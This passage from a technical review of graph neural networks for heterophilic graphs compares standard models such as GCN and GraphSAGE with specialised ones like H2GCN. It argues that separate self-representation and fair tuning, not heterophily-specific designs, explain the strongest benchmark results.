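| Amazon-ratings | 2.7 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Squirrel, filtered | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Chameleon, filtered | best version had none | 1.6 | 3.0 |

The results on filtered Chameleon do not follow this pattern. GraphSAGE's score fell more than GAT's, and the highest-scoring model was a GCN without residual connections. The graph has only 890 pages, so the differences between models are noisy, but the result suggests that a GCN that blends each node's features with those of its neighbours can be competitive on some heterophilic graphs.

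Luo and colleagues explain the benefit differently. They argue that heterophilic graphs have complex structures that call for deeper networks, which need residual connections to train well. Their best networks were deep, with nine or ten layers on Roman-empire and 12 to 15 on Minesweeper. But their nine-layer GraphSAGE reached 91.1% on Roman-empire without any residual connections, so a deep network does not need them if it already weights a node's own representation separately from its neighbors'.

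### The same effect in shallow networks

Separation also helps in shallow models. In Lin, Shi and colleagues' search, a two-layer GraphSAGE scored 78.1% on Roman-empire, 29 points above a two-layer GCN. Neither model had residual connections or normalisation, and both went through the same search.

*What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* (2026) removes the trained GNN and reports how well a classifier does on Roman-empire with fixed inputs. These inputs are built from $X$, the words' features, and $\hat A$, which averages over the graph.

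| Input to the classifier | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Own features, $X$ | 64.5 |
| Features averaged once, $\hat A X$ | 45.0 |
| Features averaged twice, $\hat A^2 X$ | 44.8 |
| All three, side by side | 76.0 |

The first two rows closely match the results of Luan and colleagues' linear pair, which were part of their case that the edges are harmful. The last row shows that the averages add 11.5 points when the classifier also receives a word's own features separately, so they contain a good deal of information that those features lack. The harm comes from replacing a word's features with the average.

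Comparing Platonov and colleagues' GAT and GAT-sep provides a similar test inside full networks. On Roman-empire, GAT scored 80.87% and GAT-sep scored 88.75%. Both had skip connections that added each layer's input unchanged, so GAT-sep's separate set of weights provides something that an ordinary skip connection does not.

An error in Luo and colleagues' table hides part of this effect. The table lists earlier scores beside the new ones, but on all four replacement datasets the earlier scores labeled "GAT" belong to GAT-sep. GAT therefore appears to gain only 1.9 points on Roman-empire from the new training. The gain over the plain GAT's earlier score is 9.8 points, though GAT-sep had already achieved most of it.

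*mHC-GNN* (2026) adds residual connections with several parallel streams between layers. In a two-layer GCN, they raised accuracy on Roman-empire from 47.4% to 71.7%. In a two-layer H2GCN, which already separates a node's representation from its neighbours', accuracy fell slightly, from 83.6% to 82.6%. The connections did help deeper versions of H2GCN. At 32 layers, accuracy was 88.5% with them and 27.8% without. Residual connections therefore seem to help shallow GCNs mainly by separating a node from its neighbours, and to help deep networks by preventing this collapse in accuracy.

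Separation explains only part of the gain. Luo and colleagues' GCN still scored 74.8% without residual connections, 26 points above the plain two-layer GCN. Depth alone cannot explain this, because *mHC-GNN* reports that a plain GCN fell from 47.4% with two layers to 26.2% with eight. Batch normalisation is a plausible explanation. Removing it lowered the score by less than a point when residual connections were present, but it may matter much more without them, and removing one component at a time cannot show that.

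Another of Zhu and colleagues' three designs, which passes the output of every layer to the final classifier, has less support. Luo and colleagues included a version of it, called jumping knowledge, in their early experiments but later dropped it from the search because it seemed unnecessary. On Roman-empire, GCN scored 91.4% with it and 91.3% without it, and GraphSAGE scored 92.2% with it and 91.1% without it. On Questions, GAT scored higher with it and GCN scored lower. The early search was less thorough, so these figures are only a rough comparison.

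### Is it still a standard GNN?

A defender of heterophily research can reply that Luo and colleagues' GCN succeeds because it uses a heterophily design. If so, its high score supports the field's main idea.

Kipf and Welling derived GCN in 2016 from a layer with separate weights for a node and its neighbours, and merged the weights to reduce the number of parameters. Luo and colleagues note that the same paper also tried residual connections. GraphSAGE also had separate weights before H2GCN did. None of these choices were related to heterophily. But Zhu and colleagues identified separating a node from its neighbours as important on heterophilic graphs and gave a theoretical reason for it, and Platonov and colleagues credit them when adding this separation to GAT.

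Papers also name their models differently. Luo and colleagues treat the residual connection as a hyperparameter and call the result GCN, while Platonov and colleagues add a suffix to the names of their separated models. *Beyond Fixed Features* (2026) also uses a suffix, tuning "GCN-sep" alongside GCN. The suffix is clearer, because a reader who sees only "GCN" cannot tell whether to expect about 49% or 91% accuracy on Roman-empire.

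High accuracy on these graphs requires keeping a node's own representation separate from its neighbours', or something that has the same effect, but not a model built for heterophily. GraphSAGE, which is a general-purpose model by any definition, came within 0.3 points of GCN on Roman-empire and 0.1 on Minesweeper. Heterophily research can take credit only for explaining why a known component matters. Luo and colleagues' results do not support more specialised ideas, such as learning how compatible each pair of classes is.

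### Unequal treatment of the specialised models

The comparison between standard and specialised models has had a serious weakness since Platonov and colleagues' experiments. They gave only the standard GNNs the added MLPs, skip connections and layer normalisation that they found important for strong performance. Most of the specialised models also kept their settings for Squirrel, even on graphs as different from it as Roman-empire, a sparse chain of words.

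Platonov and colleagues tuned more settings for the specialised models than for the standard GNNs. For the standard GNNs, they chose only the number of layers, from five options, and used the same width, dropout and learning rate everywhere. For each specialised model, they tried four or five values of the learning rate and of weight decay, because the specialised models were sensitive to these choices and the standard GNNs were not. Robustness is an advantage in practice, but sensitive models are also the most likely to perform poorly with settings borrowed from another dataset.

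Luo and colleagues increased the imbalance by copying Platonov and colleagues' scores for five specialised models and comparing them with GNNs that had gone through a far wider search. They justified copying the scores by saying they came from "well-tuned models". That description is reasonable for some of the transformers, which they retrained anyway, but poor for H2GCN on Roman-empire.

H2GCN's scores on this dataset vary almost as much as GCN's:

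| Source | H2GCN on Roman-empire (%) |
|---|---|
| Platonov and colleagues | 60.1 |
| Lin, Shi and colleagues | 63.6 |
| *mHC-GNN*, two stacked layers | 83.6 |
| *mHC-GNN*, four stacked layers | 85.8 |

The first two scores are below those of an MLP, which is strange for a model that keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours'. The classifier in *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* got 76.0% from roughly the same inputs as H2GCN, a word's own features and two averages over its surroundings. The low scores therefore probably reflect how H2GCN was built or trained more than the idea behind it. The stacked version matches the 85.7% of Platonov and colleagues' GraphSAGE, closing the 26-point gap between a standard and a specialised model.

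New runs do not always favour specialised models. *mHC-GNN* reports at most 39.8% for FAGCN on Roman-empire, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, compared with the 65.2% that Platonov and colleagues got.

### What equal tuning shows so far

Lin, Shi and colleagues partly address the objection by testing every model without residual connections or normalisation and searching systematically for each model's settings. The table gives percentage accuracy with the settings from their full search.

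| Model | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | Actor | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 66.2 | 40.2 | 37.4 | 78.6 |
| GCN | 48.9 | 43.1 | 30.9 | 59.8 |
| GraphSAGE | 78.1 | 43.2 | 35.5 | 75.7 |
| ChebNet | 80.1 | 44.6 | 37.3 | 80.0 |
| H2GCN | 63.6 | 43.2 | 34.1 | 83.1 |
| GPR-GNN | 71.7 | 44.1 | 36.3 | 80.2 |
| MixHop | 78.0 | 43.0 | 37.8 | 77.5 |

H2GCN and GPR-GNN were designed with heterophily in mind, and later benchmarks often group MixHop with them. ChebNet is a general-purpose GNN that is older than GCN. Even with the extra parts removed from the standard models, ChebNet and GraphSAGE match or beat all three on Roman-empire. On Amazon-ratings, all the GNNs are within two points of one another. H2GCN leads on Wisconsin, but a single page in that test set changes the score by two points. On Actor, no GNN clearly beats the MLP.

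This is limited evidence, since Lin, Shi and colleagues used one split per dataset, networks no wider than 64 and only 200 rounds of training. Every model on Amazon-ratings scored far below the 55% that Luo and colleagues reached, so short training may have lowered all the scores. The experiment also tests the models only in their plainest form. Giving H2GCN, GPR-GNN, FSGNN and ACM-GCN the same normalisation, residual connections, depth and hyperparameter search that GCN received would be more useful to someone choosing a model.

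Copied scores cannot establish that standard GNNs are better than specialised ones, because the specialised models might improve by 20 points if they were trained as carefully. But the claim that heterophilic graphs need specialised models fails even without comparing the two. A GraphSAGE that reaches 91% on Roman-empire is doing well no matter how badly H2GCN was trained. The claim would hold only if specialised models scored clearly higher than 91%.

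*GraphUniverse* (2025), a generator of synthetic graphs, shows that tuning all models the same way is practical. It evaluates H2GCN, FAGCN and ChebNet using the same tuning procedure as for the standard models, at five levels of homophily from 0.05 to 0.95.

### New models against old baselines

Papers from 2026 still often use much weaker baselines than those available since 2024. *Beyond Oversquashing* (2026) introduces Schrödinger GNN and reports that it is best on three of the five replacement datasets and second on the other two. The paper copies its scores for GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GT from Platonov and colleagues, so its GraphSAGE baseline on Roman-empire is 85.7% instead of 91.1%. *Neighbourhood Transformer* (2026) lists the same 2023 scores for the standard GNNs and for six specialised ones.

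*S³GNN* (2026) reports state-of-the-art results on heterophilic graphs and lists GCN at 73.7% on Roman-empire. In the same table, adding features that describe random walks from each node raised GCN to 84.8% on Roman-empire and from 89.8 to 93.8 points on Minesweeper, though accuracy on Amazon-ratings fell from 48.7% to 46.4%. The GCN-based version of GRAMA, a newer method, scored 88.6% on Roman-empire and 95.3 points on Minesweeper. Two years earlier, Luo and colleagues' GCN had scored higher than GRAMA on both datasets.

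The weakest baseline comes from Finkelshtein and colleagues, who compare their Universal Classifier with what they describe as the best reported GNNs trained on each dataset. Their baseline for Roman-empire scores 43.9%, which is below a plain GCN and more than 20 points below an MLP. Their own model scored 78.6% without any training on the dataset and 81.2% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model beats their baseline by 37 points but scores ten points below the GCN from 2024. On Amazon-ratings it scored 55.2%, level with the best retrained GNNs, so the choice of baseline matters much less there.

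Taking each model's settings from its original paper causes a different problem, because those settings may have been chosen on a different version of the dataset. *Graph homophily booster* (2026) takes the settings for every baseline this way when it tests GRAPHITE, a method that uses node features to make a graph more homophilic. Its datasets include the filtered Squirrel and Chameleon, but many of the original authors would have chosen their settings on the versions with duplicates.

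A small technical choice in a baseline can reverse a result. *What Does Graph Self-Supervision Add to Node Classification?* compares GNNs trained without labels with the same GNNs left at their random starting weights. On Roman-empire, this training slightly lowered the accuracy of a GNN called GIN when both networks used stored normalisation statistics. When the statistics were recomputed on the graph, the training appeared to add 10.3 points. Almost all of this change came from a drop in the untrained baseline's accuracy.

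The table collects some of the strongest published results. Different groups produced them with different amounts of tuning, so the table shows what each kind of model has achieved and is not a controlled ranking.

| Model | Kind | Roman-empire | Amazon-ratings | Minesweeper | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynormer | graph transformer | 92.7 | 55.0 | 97.5 | 78.9 |
| CDE | heterophily-specific | 91.6 | 47.6 | 95.5 | 75.2 |
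| GCN with residual connections | standard | 91.3 | 53.8 | 97.9 | 79.0 |
| GraphSAGE | standard | 91.1 | 55.4 | 97.8 | 77.2 |
| H2GCN with added connections | heterophily-specific | 88.5 | – | – | – |
| FSGNN | heterophily-specific | 79.9 | 52.7 | 90.1 | 78.9 |

CDE, whose scores are listed in *Neighbourhood Transformer*, is the only specialised model here that matches the retrained standard GNNs on Roman-empire. It leads GCN there by 0.4 points, about one standard error for a single test set of 5,700 words, but is six points behind on Amazon-ratings. FSGNN matches GCN on Questions, even though it had only the light tuning of 2023. None of these specialised models clearly beats well-trained baselines on any of the four datasets, but most have yet to receive the same training.
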